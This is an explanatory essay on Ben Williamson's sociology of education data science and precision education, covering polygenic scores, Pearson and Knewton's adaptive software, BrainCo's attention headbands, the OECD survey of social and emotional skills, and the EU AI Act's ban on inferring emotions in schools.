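# Ben Williamson on education data science, precision education and digital policy sociology

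## What are education data science and precision education, and how does Williamson study them?

Ben Williamson is a sociologist of education at the University of Edinburgh. He studies how software, data and biology become sources of knowledge about pupils, and what education authorities do with that knowledge. According to *Ben Williamson*, an older profile in The Conversation, he worked at the University of Exeter and at Futurelab, an education technology organisation, before becoming a lecturer at the University of Stirling. There he led a publicly funded seminar series, Code Acts in Education, which is also the name of his research blog. His book *Big Data in Education* came out in 2017. In 2025, the blog of the European Educational Research Association (EERA) listed him as Senior Lecturer and Co-Director of Edinburgh's Centre for Research in Digital Education. *Digital Education Governance*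 (Williamson, 2016) deals with the code, databases and platforms that authorities use to run schooling. Much of his later work concerns "intimate data", his term for data about students' emotions, bodies, brains and genes.

### Education data science

Education data science applies data mining, machine learning and statistics to digital records of learning. Data mining is the search for patterns in large collections of records. In machine learning, a program adjusts a model to past examples until the model can classify or predict new ones. The records are produced when students study on a computer, and include clicks, log files and answers to test questions. In a 2015 post for the Connected Learning Alliance, *Learning in the Digital Microlaboratory of Educational Data Science*, Williamson also included online conversations, the marks students give one another, and the routes they take through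 web pages.

Suppose a university wants to know which students are likely to abandon an online course. An analyst takes the logs of earlier students, whose results the university already has, and fits a model that links dropping out to measures such as the days since a student last logged in and the share of exercises attempted. The model then estimates each current student's probability of dropping out. The logs record activity throughout the course without anyone having to set a test, whereas an end-of-term exam measures what a student can do on one day.

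Philip Piety, Daniel Hickey and MJ Bishop, whose 2014 account Williamson relies on, date the field to between 2004 and 2007. Williamson's own fuller history, a chapter in *Digital Disruption in Teaching*, starts in the 1990s, when governments built data systems to check schools against performance targets. Businesses were meanwhile using "business intelligence" software to analyse their performance, and around 2005 researchers adapted these tools for a new field, educational data mining. Learning analytics developed at about the same time, from the records of course websites and massive open online courses. The two communities later grew closer. Learning analytics acquired a professional society, journals and an annual conference, and well-funded centres appeared at places including Stanford University and the education company Pearson.

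In Williamson's account, policy came first. Demands for accountability led to funding for data systems, and a science of those data followed. He also describes influence in the other direction, with think tanks, consultancies and international organisations selling analytics to ministries as a way to monitor performance and reform whole school systems. Neither part of this history shows scientists giving governments an agenda they did not already have.

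The field also began to consider data beyond clicks and keystrokes. In a 2014 Stanford report, Roy Pea, a specialist in educational technology, proposed collecting facial expressions by webcam, along with eye movements and skin temperature, as indirect signs of how learning was going. The proposal is little evidence of what schools were doing, but it connects the analysis of clicks to the intimate data that Williamson now studies.

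### Precision education, with and without DNA

The phrase "precision education" comes from precision medicine, in which researchers combine genetic and other data about patients to fit treatment to the individual. People in education have used it for rather different purposes. Young (2017), in *‘Precision Education’ Hopes to Apply Big Data to Lift Diverse Student Groups*, reported on National University, where professors were dividing their courses into small pieces and preparing several explanations of each concept. Staff could then choose among the materials much as a doctor chooses among treatments, but without needing genetic data.

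School psychologists have their own version of precision education. Williamson (2019), in *Digital policy sociology*, quotes the question that Clayton Cook, Stephen Kilgus and Matthew Burns put at its centre in 2018: "What intervention worked for whom and how did it work?" Two reading programmes may produce the same average gain even though one helps pupils who struggle to sound out words and the other helps pupils with a small vocabulary. To find out which pupils each programme helps, a psychologist needs to know what each pupil could do beforehand, which programme the pupil followed, and what the pupil could do afterwards. Schools can collect all of this during ordinary teaching.

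Robert Plomin, a behavioural geneticist at King's College London, means something else by precision education. Writing with Sophie von Stumm in 2018, he proposed to "customize education" by analogy with precision medicine. In his book *Blueprint*, published the same year, he explains that this would use polygenic scores, which are statistical predictions calculated from DNA. The scores would indicate a pupil's likely strengths and weaknesses, so that schools could step in early "to prevent problems and promote promise". Plomin's version requires genetic data from each child and, before that, from a very large number of other people. A polygenic score is available at birth, whereas the psychologists' evidence exists only once a pupil has tried something.

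Williamson groups both versions with brain-based approaches, such as headsets that record the brain's electrical activity while pupils work. He has reasons to group them, since the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has promoted a "science of learning" that runs from cells to classrooms, and the Jacobs Foundation, a philanthropic funder, supports research combining genetic, neural, behavioural and social data. But the grouping can mislead readers into counting the success of the psychologists' methods as evidence for genetic testing, or the reverse, when a school that adopts those methods has not moved any closer to genetic testing.

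Current usage makes the problem worse, because much of it has nothing to do with biology. EDUCAUSE Review's *From Personalized to Precision Learning* (2025) uses "precision learning" for university teaching fitted to a single learner using better data systems and constantly updated learner profiles. CRPE's *Precision learning has the potential to do what personalized learning could not* takes a cancer centre, Fred Hutch, as its model because of the centre's disciplined use of shared protocols, team decisions and constant feedback, and it says outright that biology alone does not govern learning.

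Scientists have responded to the criticism that using genetics in education would limit children. BOLD's *Precision education*, an article on a blog about learning and development, acknowledges the fear that schools might test children and group them by supposedly fixed ability, but replies that researchers do not study the components of learning in order to hold anyone back. Williamson responded on the same blog in *A biosocial view on precision education*. He worried less about the researchers' motives than about what others might do with their work, especially governments with political aims for children's brains and genes, and companies with platforms full of personal data. He also called the criticism that social scientists misunderstand genetics and neuroscience "probably true", and asked for joint research.

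### How a polygenic score is made

People's DNA is almost identical, but it varies from person to person at millions of known positions, usually by a single chemical letter. Everyone inherits one copy of most positions from each parent, so a person carries zero, one or two copies of a given variant.

A genome-wide association study uses existing data on the DNA and outcomes of a large group of people. In education, the outcome is usually the number of years a person spent in school, college and university. Researchers take genetic variants one at a time and estimate how much longer, on average, people with an extra copy stayed in education, after adjusting for factors such as age, sex and ancestry. That estimate is the variant's weight. A 2018 study of 1.1 million people, which Williamson discusses at length, linked more than a thousand variants to educational attainment, each with a very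 small weight.

To score a new person, the researchers multiply each weight by the number of copies that person carries and add up the results:

score = (weight₁ × copies₁) + (weight₂ × copies₂) + … + (weightₙ × copiesₙ)

Here is an invented case with three variants.

| Variant | Weight | Copies | Weight × copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 2 | 0.04 |
| B | −0.01 | 1 | −0.01 |
| C | 0.03 | 0 | 0.00 |
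| **Score** | | | **0.03** |

Someone with no copies of A, one of B and two of C would score 0.05. Neither figure means much alone, so researchers report where a person's score falls within the spread of scores in a reference group. Real scores use thousands of variants or more, and the weights need further adjustment because neighbouring stretches of DNA tend to be inherited together, but the calculation is still a sum. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Navigating genomics and education* (2025), which calls the score a "polygenic index", also describes it as a sum of many very small effects.

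Williamson's summaries can mislead a newcomer on this point. In a keynote lecture published by the National Education Policy Center as *The Birth of the Bio-Edu-Data-Sciences* (2025), he correctly calls the score a sum total, but he also describes the variants as interacting to influence behaviour. They may well interact in the body, but the standard calculation has no term for interactions, so each variant contributes the same amount whatever the others are. He is more accurate when he says that the scores reflect correlations. A variant's weight shows that it was associated with longer schooling in a particular sample, but not why.

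### Policy sociology

Williamson approaches education data science and precision education as a policy sociologist, studying how people make, contest and change policies in practice. Policy sociology took shape in Britain in the late 1980s and 1990s, when researchers such as Jenny Ozga and Stephen Ball became dissatisfied with scholarship that treated policy as instructions handed down from above and research as a way to improve delivery. A policy sociologist studying a new reading test asks who wanted it, which proposals it beat and what teachers did with it, rather than whether schools are running it properly. Ozga focused on the sources of a policy and on conflicts inside the state. Ball wanted researchers to follow policies into schools and watch how they "evolve, change and decay through time and space".

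International test scores are the standard example of what this approach can reveal. Since 2000 the OECD has run PISA, a regular test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science, and published the results on a common scale. The OECD cannot order any country to change its schools, but the first results, published in December 2001, placed Germany below the average, and within about two years the education ministers of its states had agreed common standards for what pupils should learn. Sotiria Grek, a sociologist whom Williamson cites, called this kind of influence "governing by numbers". Because a score leaves out most of what is particular to a classroom, a minister can use it in a budget meeting or compare it with Finland's.

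Williamson's extension, "digital policy sociology", which he offers as a "tentative category", applies the same questions to software, data systems and the technical experts behind them. He reasons that if test scores can steer government policy, it is worth knowing who designs the next generation of measurements and what assumptions they build in. He isn't opposed to educational data as such. In Data-Driven Innovation's *Ben Williamson*, a profile for a University of Edinburgh programme, he said that data innovation promises benefits to citizens "only if it is done in an ethically-informed way".

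Williamson's evidence is mostly documents. His case studies of Stanford and Pearson in *Who owns educational theory?* draw on reports, websites, presentations and similar material. He calls his method genealogy, which means tracing how a present-day field formed out of particular alliances, conflicts and accidents. It is a good way to find out what organisations want, who pays them and whom they work with, but a poor way to find out whether anyone acted on their advice. For example, a company's website can show that it advertises a headband for measuring attention, but not that schools bought it, let alone that a minister changed a policy because of it.

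### The claim about policy

Williamson's wording on whether computational sciences increasingly set the agenda for education policy varies by subject and is strongest on software. In the 2019 article, he wrote that the instruments which software engineers and data specialists design "have become integral to the formation, enactment and effects of education policy". This covers every stage of a policy and describes a change that has already happened. His wording was nearly as strong on the sciences themselves, which he wrote in *New digital laboratories of experimental knowledge production* (2020) "are becoming authoritative in educational research and policy debates". He was more careful about biology, at least at first, writing in the 2019 abstract only that intimate data "have potential to become" a source of policy knowledge. A later post, the National Education Policy Center's *Genetic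 Predispositions in Education Policy*, goes further and calls a new government-backed research centre in England a "significant institutionalization" of brain science and genetics as a basis for policy.

These claims need separate evidence. Software is integral if a ministry can't run its funding formula without it, even if politicians chose the formula. Experts can have authority in a debate without getting the decision they want. To set the agenda, they would have to get a government to take up a problem it would otherwise have ignored, or change which remedies ministers were prepared to consider.

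## Who controls knowledge about learning, according to Williamson?

Experts need findings to influence an education ministry. In *Who owns educational theory?* (2017), Williamson asks who will be able to produce those findings once most of the evidence about learning sits in large digital databases. He argues that the work is moving from universities to companies, which own the data, the software that analyses them and the products that apply the results. In *Digital methodologies of education governance* (2016), he had already called Pearson a "methodological gatekeeper", meaning that it could help decide what counts as learning by controlling how people measure it.

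### Methodological capital

In the 2017 paper, Williamson uses a framework from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. For Bourdieu, a field is a partly independent area of activity, such as law or academic research, where people compete for whatever is valued there. They compete with money (economic capital), recognised knowledge and credentials (cultural capital) and useful connections (social capital). Williamson treats education data science as a young field and finds all three kinds of capital in it, in the form of grants, new research findings, and ties to companies and governments.

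He adds "methodological capital", the advantage a field gains from owning scarce research methods, data and tools. A professor with an idea about why pupils get stuck on fractions can interview thirty of them. A company whose software teaches fractions to a million pupils can examine every wrong answer, change the lesson for half the pupils and compare the results. If funders and officials come to expect evidence on that scale, the professor loses influence, even if the idea was right. The concept is a little loose, because Williamson's definition includes the ability to win funding and partnerships, which economic and social capital already cover. It adds control of methods that other researchers can't afford to copy.

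Williamson then describes a loop in which a company collects data through its teaching software, uses the data to form a theory of how pupils learn, and builds the theory into the next version, which it sells to schools. The new version generates more data, which the company can show to governments as evidence that its approach works. Williamson mostly writes that this "may" or "could" happen. In his abstract, he states more firmly that ownership of the means of analysis "has become concentrated in the activities of for-profit companies".

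### Stanford and Pearson

His evidence comes from the documents of two organisations. Doctoral students at Stanford founded the Lytics Lab in 2012 under Roy Pea, to study the records of the university's open online courses. The lab's projects included tools for predicting who would drop out. Several of its researchers, including Pea, also belonged to a working group funded by the Gates and MacArthur foundations. The group grew out of an event the Gates Foundation organised in Chicago in 2011. At its meetings, the Stanford researchers met people from Pearson, Intel, Khan Academy, testing agencies, the White House and the US Department of Education.

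In his 2014 report for the group, Pea asked governments to support new degrees in education data science and made "creating a model of the learner" a leading aim of the field. Such a model is a set of estimates of what a student knows, finds hard and misunderstands, which software can use to pick the next task. The sequence of events suggests that a foundation helped create the field rather than only funding work already under way. Government's role is less clear, since officials came to the meetings but Williamson does not identify a decision they made as a result.

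Pearson opened its Center for Digital Data, Analytics and Adaptive Learning in 2012 under John Behrens, who also took part in the working group. The centre's staff looked for patterns in data from online lessons. Williamson acknowledges that Pearson apparently closed it in a 2016 restructuring. The company had a more direct connection to policy through testing. Williamson notes that in 2014 it won the contract to write the frameworks that set out what the OECD's 2018 PISA tests would measure. This gave Pearson real influence over a measurement governments care about, although it was working as a contractor to the OECD.

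Williamson chose these two cases because they had made the field visible. But organisations chosen for their prominence will look dominant whatever the rest of the field is like. One of the two is a university, and Williamson lists other research centres in Sydney, at the Open University in Britain and at the University of Texas at Arlington. To show that ownership had become concentrated, he would have needed to track over several years who held the largest datasets, who employed the researchers and who published the papers.

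### How Knewton's software chose a lesson

From 2011, Pearson used software from Knewton, a New York company, to make its online courses adaptive. The software chose each student's next task based on their earlier answers. People first divided a course into small pieces and labelled each piece with the concepts it taught or tested. They also linked the concepts, recording, for instance, that adding fractions depends on finding a common denominator. Knewton called the resulting map a "knowledge graph".

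When a pupil got ½ + ⅓ wrong, this type of software could lower its estimate of how well the pupil understood common denominators and offer an exercise on them. Knewton also used the answers of all its students to adjust the links between concepts, so the route it recommended could change over time.

Williamson points out that people classified the content before the algorithm learned anything. They took their categories from learning science, which is largely psychology, so the software that schools bought already contained a theory that knowledge comes in separable pieces and that each pupil learns best by following an individual route through them.

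Researchers in the field accept much of this. Piety, Hickey and Bishop wrote in 2014 that such tools "encode various theories of learning". That leaves open how much theory they encode. According to *Unlocking the potential of technology in education*, Knewton's concepts were not tied to a particular book or pedagogy, so they could connect material across subjects and school years. The map recorded which ideas depended on which, and the publisher decided how to explain them. A textbook's table of contents also reflects a view about the order of topics, but a teacher can read it and skip a chapter, whereas Knewton kept its algorithms private.

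The theories behind adaptive products often came from universities. Ithaka S+R's *Personalizing Post-Secondary Education* lists published academic ideas that these products draw on, including cognitive load theory, which concerns the limits of working memory. A software patent doesn't necessarily let a company stop others from testing the idea behind the software.

### The "theory gap"

Behrens argued in 2013 that digital data would produce results faster than existing theories could make sense of them, leaving a "theory gap". In *Impacts of the Digital Ocean on Education* (DiCerbo and Behrens, 2014), he and his Pearson colleague Kristen DiCerbo expected schools to rely less on a yearly test once software could record what pupils did every day. Herold (2014) reported that Pearson offered this as "an aspirational vision". Pearson hoped to use the patterns in such data to build new theories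 of learning.

Williamson replied in a Connected Learning Alliance blog post, *Turning Digital Learning Into Intellectual Property* (2016). He argued that nobody can enter "learning" into a database without first deciding what will count as a sign of it, so anything Pearson found would be "pre-defined" by the categories it started with. Pearson published a critique by Williamson on its own blog and also published a response. This surprised the online-learning specialist Stephen Downes, who agreed with Williamson in *Educational data, Pearson and the ‘theory gap’* that no data are neutral between theories.

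DiCerbo and Behrens had called for research combining data science with learning science, so they expected to start from existing theory, and Pearson's case did not depend on neutral data. The remaining dispute is over how far the starting categories limit the conclusions, and "pre-defined" is too strong. If a model treats fractions as one skill and predicts badly for pupils who can add them but not divide them, an analyst can split the category in two. Williamson's objection is stronger for things that nobody recorded. Software cannot detect that poor sleep or a noisy classroom matters if it has no data on either.

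Williamson concedes at the end of the 2017 paper that it would be inaccurate to describe data science "solely in terms of positivist biases", meaning the belief that facts need no interpretation. He still thinks data scientists tend to neglect social and political causes. He also quotes Bill Cope and Mary Kalantzis, two education researchers sympathetic to big data, who say that machine learning makes theory more necessary because someone has to decide what the patterns mean.

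### What became of Knewton and the Watson tutor

Pearson was leaving Knewton before the 2017 paper came out. It had helped lead a $33 million investment in the company in 2011, but in the summer of 2016 its managers told investors they would phase Knewton out of future products (Wan, 2017, *Pearson, an Investor in Knewton, Is ‘Phasing Out’ Partnership on Adaptive Products*). Pearson was building its own replacement. Knewton also supplied some of Pearson's direct competitors, and McGraw-Hill had its own adaptive platform, so no company had a monopoly.

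Knewton had previously licensed its technology to publishers, but in 2018 it began selling its own courses for $44 each, using openly licensed teaching material, according to Campus Technology's *Knewton Releases $44 Adaptive Digital Textbooks* (2018). The publisher Wiley bought Knewton's assets in May 2019. Etherington (2019), in *Wiley Education Acquires Knewton*, reports that Knewton had raised $182 million in total and had to borrow in the year before the sale. More than half a dozen similar companies were sold in that period, and the analyst Phil Hill told Ubell (2019), in *The Adaptive Learning Market Shakes Out*, that most had sold "from positions of weakness and need". Wiley still runs Knewton's courseware, Alta, as service notices from February 2026 in Pingoru's *Wiley Knewton Alta Outage History* show.

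Pearson's other partner was IBM, which wanted to turn Watson, its quiz-winning computer system, into a tutor. Williamson expected the deal to let Watson "penetrate into educational institutions at huge scale" (Connected Learning Alliance blog, November 2016). Pearson put a Watson tutor into Revel, its line of digital course materials, where it chatted with students about their reading, but the larger project failed. According to Toppo's *A Cautionary AI tale* (2024), IBM spent more than $100 million and assigned 130 technologists to the project, but students typed shorter and shorter answers, or just "IDK", and the team found little or no effect on learning. DiCerbo, who worked on the project at Pearson for more than a year, said Watson could not cope with unexpected questions from students.

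These failures count against Williamson's expectation that owning data and algorithms would give these companies authority over theories of learning. Knewton had years of data from its publishing partners and still ran short of money, but its troubles did not return any data to universities. In another post, *Examining Elite Data Power* (Connected Learning Alliance, 2017), Williamson acknowledged that Pearson had scaled back or ended some activities, but he took its plan for a single global learning platform as a bid for "a form of data monopoly".

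Pearson kept the ability to experiment on the students who used its products. Education Week (2018) described a trial in which Pearson added encouraging messages to its software for learning programming, including one that told students some people had tried a question 26 times. Outside researchers could not have run that trial without Pearson's cooperation. Pearson did share some of its knowledge in 2016, when it released its principles for designing lessons under an open licence, although EdSurge's *Pearson Bets One Small Step for Research Is a Leap for Learning* (2016) observed that most of them were common sense to specialists. Publishing principles also gives other researchers much less than sharing the student records they would need to repeat an analysis.

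### Learning engineers and their machines

By 2020 Williamson was writing less about who owned the products and more about the people and machines doing the research. *New digital laboratories* discusses learning engineering at length. This is the use of learning science, data and engineering methods to design and adjust teaching. A learning engineer might write two versions of a worked example, show each to half the students on a course, keep the one that helps more, then repeat this with the next example. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI at Carnegie Mellon University, coined the term in the 1960s, and universities including Carnegie Mellon and MIT revived it around 2013.

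Williamson documents an organised attempt to make learning engineering a profession. The IEEE, an engineering association that sets technical standards, leads a consortium of more than 60 organisations, including Google and IBM, which works on the skills a learning engineer should have. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic company of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, invests in learning science, and its learning science director has promoted the role. In 2019 the OECD published a report urging the use of AI and data mining in education policy and practice, which matters most for policy because governments were part of its audience. But none of this shows how many learning engineers schools or ministries employ, or whether any government acted on the OECD's advice.

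The paper's more philosophical claim is about "knowledge infrastructure", the people, institutions, standards and machines that together produce and maintain a body of knowledge. Williamson argues that research machines "at least partly structure how experts think". Genetics is one of his examples, since no one could find faint associations across millions of DNA variants by hand. The claim is hard to dispute in this form, and it would apply equally to other research instruments, such as the microscope.

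Williamson also makes the stronger claim that the methods help create the objects they are supposed to describe. To support this, a researcher would have to show that teams studying the same pupils with different instruments reach different conclusions because of the instruments. Williamson did not observe any laboratories for the paper, and he says the subject needs more empirical study.

### Who holds the data now

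Researchers without a commercial platform have more sources of evidence than a reader of the 2017 paper might expect. Carnegie Mellon's DataShop, for example, lets them download records of students using tutoring software. Universities also run their own trials of AI tools. They can test whether a chatbot improves exam results by giving it to some students and not others, without seeing the company's records. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* counted over 800 academic papers relevant to AI in schools by October 2025, though few could establish cause and effect. Walker, Fesler and colleagues found 52 causal studies for their 2026 update, up from 20 in a review that March.

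Many people can now produce evidence about AI in education, and the volume is growing, but Williamson doubts that much of it is any good. In a post republished by the National Education Policy Center as *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, he argues that the quality varies enormously, and he cites SpringerNature's retraction of a 2025 article on the effects of ChatGPT. This is a different complaint from the one he made in 2017.

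His older worry applies more to the AI companies than it did to Knewton. A trial can show whether a chatbot helped students, but researchers need the conversations to find out how students used it. Those conversations belong to the company that runs the model. In April 2025 Anthropic published a study of how university students use its model Claude, based on hundreds of thousands of anonymised conversations. Outsiders can survey students about how they use Claude, but they cannot check Anthropic's analysis against the conversations unless the company gives them access.

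DiCerbo's career shows how the dependence has changed. She left Pearson and later joined Khan Academy, a nonprofit, where she and its founder were among the first people outside OpenAI to use GPT-4. Toppo reports that they got access by offering to help OpenAI with biology exam questions. DiCerbo found that the model could hold the open-ended conversations that Watson could not, and Khan Academy rewrote its 2023 plans around a technology that another organisation owned.

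Some learning analytics researchers share Williamson's concern about commercial power. Simon Buckingham Shum, a professor of learning informatics at the University of Technology Sydney, said that education is "absolutely a marketplace for these companies", in remarks that Downes highlighted in July 2026. Buckingham Shum works in the field that Williamson criticises, and in 2017 Williamson named the university as one of the field's leading centres.

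## What does the 2021 paper on digital policy sociology argue, and how well?

In *Digital policy sociology*, published online in November 2019 and in a journal issue in 2021, Williamson examines how people produce data about children's moods and brain activity. He is concerned that governments will treat such intimate data as plain facts about children. He proposes a method for studying this and tries it on three kinds of data.

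### Tracing a piece of policy knowledge

Policy sociologists were already studying the ministries, think tanks and international organisations that shape schooling. Williamson combines their approach with digital sociology, the study of how software and data affect what people can know about society. He also uses Jenny Ozga's idea of "epistemic governance", governing through the production and control of expert knowledge.

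Suppose an international survey finds that 15-year-olds in one city cope with stress less well than those in another. A conventional study might begin when the mayor reads the result. A researcher using Williamson's method would start earlier, because other people have already decided what coping with stress means by the time the mayor sees a number. The researcher would find out who wrote the questions, which software delivered and scored them, how statisticians made the two cities comparable, who paid, and who is now urging cities to act.

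The paper carries out only part of this programme. Williamson relies on documents, as in his other work, and does not examine any product's code. He admits at the end that a "forensic understanding" of these technologies "remains lacking".

### Questionnaires, headsets and DNA chips

His psychological example is the OECD's survey of social and emotional skills, which covers traits such as persistence, empathy and stress resistance. He describes it as a mixture of an online test, data on how students type, a personality profile and economists' methods for valuing skills. He discusses it alongside a 2016 World Economic Forum report that promoted facial recognition and wearable sensors for detecting students' emotions. These facial recognition systems match facial movements to a catalogue of expressions, then assign an emotion to each. The second step is doubtful because a frowning pupil may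 be angry or concentrating.

The OECD and the Forum differ more than Williamson suggests. He attributes a mixture of facial coding, personality profiling and sensors for bodily arousal to the two together. But the enthusiasm for cameras and sensors came from the Forum. The OECD describes self-reports as its established method, so its results come mainly from what students write about themselves.

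The main tool for collecting brain data is electroencephalography (EEG), in which electrodes on the scalp pick up the small voltage changes that large groups of brain cells produce together. To turn the signal into an attention score, engineers can train a program on recordings of people doing known tasks. The program then estimates how closely a new recording resembles concentration. Someone has to choose which tasks count as concentrating, and a pupil who is thinking hard about something other than the lesson might still score well.

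Williamson's commercial example is FocusEDU, a headband and software package from BrainCo, a company that began in a Harvard incubator. BrainCo offered teachers live data on their pupils' engagement. It also sold neurofeedback exercises, in which users see their own brain signals and try to change them. The Brainwave Learning Center, a partnership between Stanford University and a Silicon Valley school, put a brainwave recording studio inside the school. The Center was a research project rather than a product for sale, so it is a different kind of evidence about where schools were heading.

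The genetic case is Robert Plomin's proposal to tailor teaching with polygenic scores. Williamson focuses on the DNA chip that supplies the data for these scores. The chip carries short strands of DNA. When a laboratory washes a person's DNA over it, fragments stick to the strands they match, and a scanner reads which variants the person has. The chip covers only the positions in the genome that its designers selected, and researchers estimate many of the others statistically. Plomin's chips come from Illumina, one of the world's largest biotechnology companies, and Williamson concludes that policy knowledge made this way is "inseparable from the market logics" of the industry. Plomin's research does depend on a supplier, but Williamson does not show that this altered any finding.

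### The argument, step by step

Williamson does not number his steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The people who build and use these instruments assume that attention, curiosity or aptitude exists independently of the instrument. Alain Desrosières, a French historian of statistics, called this assumption "metrological realism". Williamson infers it from how organisations describe their tools, so this step is interpretation.
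2. Questionnaires, headsets and DNA chips convert pupils into standard data that computers can store, combine and search. In Williamson's phrase, bodies become "machine-readable". He documents this well, since the devices and datasets existed.
3. The resulting data are not a copy of the pupil. People chose the signals, the categories and the statistics, and different choices would have produced different data. The support here is theory, together with other scholars' studies of biology and the data industry.
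4. Organisations that governments listen to promote the data as a basis for policy. Williamson has direct evidence of this in OECD reports and in Plomin's own writing.
5. Schools and governments start to treat the measured traits as things to adjust, and pupils become targets of intervention. Williamson says that bodies may become "machine-writable" too. This is mostly a forecast, and BrainCo's neurofeedback exercises are the nearest thing to an example.

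The argument's last step does not depend on its first. An official who knows that an attention score is a rough human invention can still use it to select children for extra training, and a scientist who believes attention is real can oppose using the score that way. The political risk comes from what organisations recommend and governments adopt, regardless of what anyone believes about the nature of measurement.

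"Machine-writable" also describes genetics poorly, because Plomin proposes to change teaching, not DNA. Williamson himself quotes the genetics researcher Daniel Belsky, who said the "treatments" would be policies and programmes that alter children's environments "rather than their physiologies". Governments have adjusted children's environments for as long as they have run schools, though using DNA to choose the adjustments would be new.

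### Does the argument hold?

A measurement can be accurate even though people constructed it. People chose the zero point and the size of a degree on the Celsius scale, and a thermometer can still show that Tuesday was warmer than Monday. To discredit an attention score, a critic would have to show that it fails to track attention, perhaps by comparing it with what pupils remember of the lesson, and Williamson reports no such test.

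He could fairly answer that he never called the data false. His point is that objectivity takes work, and that the work involves choices a minister never sees. The OECD has since supplied a good example in its plans for the third round of its survey, which aims to report the share of students below the minimum skill level required "to succeed and thrive in life". Experts have to choose that level because the data can't determine it, and if they set it a little higher, more children fall short. This is a strong reply, but it is a reason to publish and dispute the choices, not to stop measuring.

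Scientists can also object that they know their instruments are imperfect and say so. The standard model in psychological testing is:

observed score = true score + error

A questionnaire's reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true scores. If reliability is 0.8, a fifth of the variation is error. The OECD published the procedures and statistics behind its claims of validity and comparability in a technical report on the 2023 round of its survey, which makes it hard to accuse the OECD of mistaking its numbers for reality.

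But the equation deals with only one kind of error. In this model, a "true score" is the average a student would get over endless repetitions of the same questionnaire, so a questionnaire that consistently measures the wrong thing can still be very reliable. In the 2023 results, according to the Educational Research Institute's *Poland joins the International Survey on Social and Emotional Skills (SSES)*, 15-year-old boys scored higher than girls on stress resistance, and girls' assessments of their own competence fell relative to boys' between the ages of 10 and 15. Girls may become worse at handling stress as they grow up, or they may become harder on themselves. Self-reports alone can't show which explanation is right, and a city would want to know before paying for stress training.

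Kalervo Gulson and Sam Sellar, whose approach is close to Williamson's, offer another reply. In a panel with Williamson (Witzenberger, Gulson and colleagues, 2020, *Measured Education*), they discussed facial recognition in schools and argued that machine learning outputs are inherently uncertain but reach users as authoritative decisions. This moves the complaint from the scientists to the people who use the results. A margin of error in a technical appendix does little good if the teacher's screen shows a single number. Researchers could observe how often teachers and officials ignore the margin, and the argument needs that evidence.

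Another weakness is that "precision education" covers both the OECD's questionnaire and the school psychologists' methods. Neither depends on biology, so the claims about machine-readable bodies apply to them loosely or not at all. Williamson's best defence is that some organisations do combine the approaches. The Precision Learning Center at the University of California set out to base teaching on psychology, brain science and genetics. One of its partners, a laboratory called BrainLENS, combined brain imaging with genetic analysis and aimed to influence policymakers. Such links justify studying the network as a whole, though claims about each member still need separate evidence.

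The paper mostly documents aims and advocacy rather than influence, but Williamson sometimes writes as if more had happened, as when he says that the OECD and the Forum "are already establishing a precision science" of students' personalities. The case for writing so early is that measurement systems are easier to change before governments depend on them, and Williamson does present the article as an "initial attempt". An early warning can be useful, but it is not evidence that what it warns about has happened. That can now be checked against several years of later events.

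### The OECD survey after 2019

The OECD survey is the least exotic of the technologies in the paper, and it has lasted best. Its first round took place in ten cities in 2019, and its second in six countries and ten regions in 2023. Poland joined for the third round, with data collection in 2026 and results due in the second half of 2027. Each participant pays the OECD €150,000 over three years, on top of its local costs.

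Some cities have acted on the results. In Sintra, Portugal, the municipality and the Gulbenkian Foundation gave groups of schools a report on their students' skills and asked them to draw up action plans. The municipality then hired a specialist team to help the schools for two years. Bogotá's education authority drew on the findings in its plans for safer and more supportive schools. Helsinki worked with its university to produce dashboards that let teachers follow students' social and emotional skills.

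All of this comes from material the OECD uses to recruit new participants, so it had every reason to pick successes. The cities had also volunteered, so they were presumably already interested in social and emotional skills. Even so, a municipality that hires staff to help schools respond to their survey results is doing what Williamson predicted, on a small scale and without needing sensors. For the third round, the OECD plans to assess at least one skill, probably cooperation, by giving students everyday situations to resolve. That reduces its reliance on self-description without requiring bodily measurements.

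### BrainCo's headbands in China

The headbands did much worse. Xiaoshun Central Primary School in Jinhua, eastern China, had 50 of them. After a Wall Street Journal report on the school drew attention in China, local authorities ordered it to suspend their use on 31 October 2019, and a hashtag about the suspension passed 77 million views on the social network Weibo, according to Quartz's *A mind reading headband is facing backlash in China*. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, suggested that schools would do better to make lessons more interesting than to monitor attention with machines.

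Reports disagree about the trial. Quartz reports that the school displayed students' attention levels to the whole class as rockets on a screen. In the South China Morning Post's *Chinese primary school stops using headbands to study pupils’ concentration levels*, BrainCo insists that teachers saw only the class average and that the device was for training concentration, not monitoring brains. A district official said parents had raised no objections and that the headbands had helped pupils focus. The same newspaper's *Chinese parents stop school from using brain-monitoring headbands on their kids* says that the trial ended at the parents' request. Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site, adds that a former pupil who had invested in BrainCo donated the headbands. They therefore came from a private gift, not from a ministry's decision that brain data should guide teaching.

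The suspension came less than four weeks before Williamson's paper went online, presumably too late for the paper to discuss it. The episode supports his view that such devices are contentious, but it counts against any expectation that governments would simply welcome them. BrainCo has prospered in other areas. Constantin (2026), in *China's BrainCo bets brain tech is a headband, not surgery*, describes bionic hands with US regulatory approval and a consumer device intended to help people sleep. These products don't show how many classrooms still use its headbands.

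### The European ban on inferring emotions

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, prohibits selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. National authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

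*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, which it defines broadly enough to include EEG and typing patterns as well as faces and voices. A school may not use biometric data to infer students' interest or attention. It may track eye movements to catch cheating in an online exam, as long as the software does not also detect anxiety. A language app that detects emotions is legal for someone learning at home, but a school may not require its students to use it.

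The exceptions are narrow. A school could use emotion recognition to assist a student with autism, but not to look for burnout or depression across a year group. The Commission restricts therapeutic uses to certified medical devices. It also allows emotion recognition in role-play, such as when training actors or teachers, if the results cannot affect anyone's grades.

On this reading, a headband that scores attention in class would be illegal in the EU. There is some room for argument, because the guidelines are not binding and the Act's examples of emotions, such as happiness and amusement, do not include attention. The Future of Privacy Forum also finds it unclear whether the ban covers intentions, such as a plan to drop out of school, or software that detects emotions only as a secondary function.

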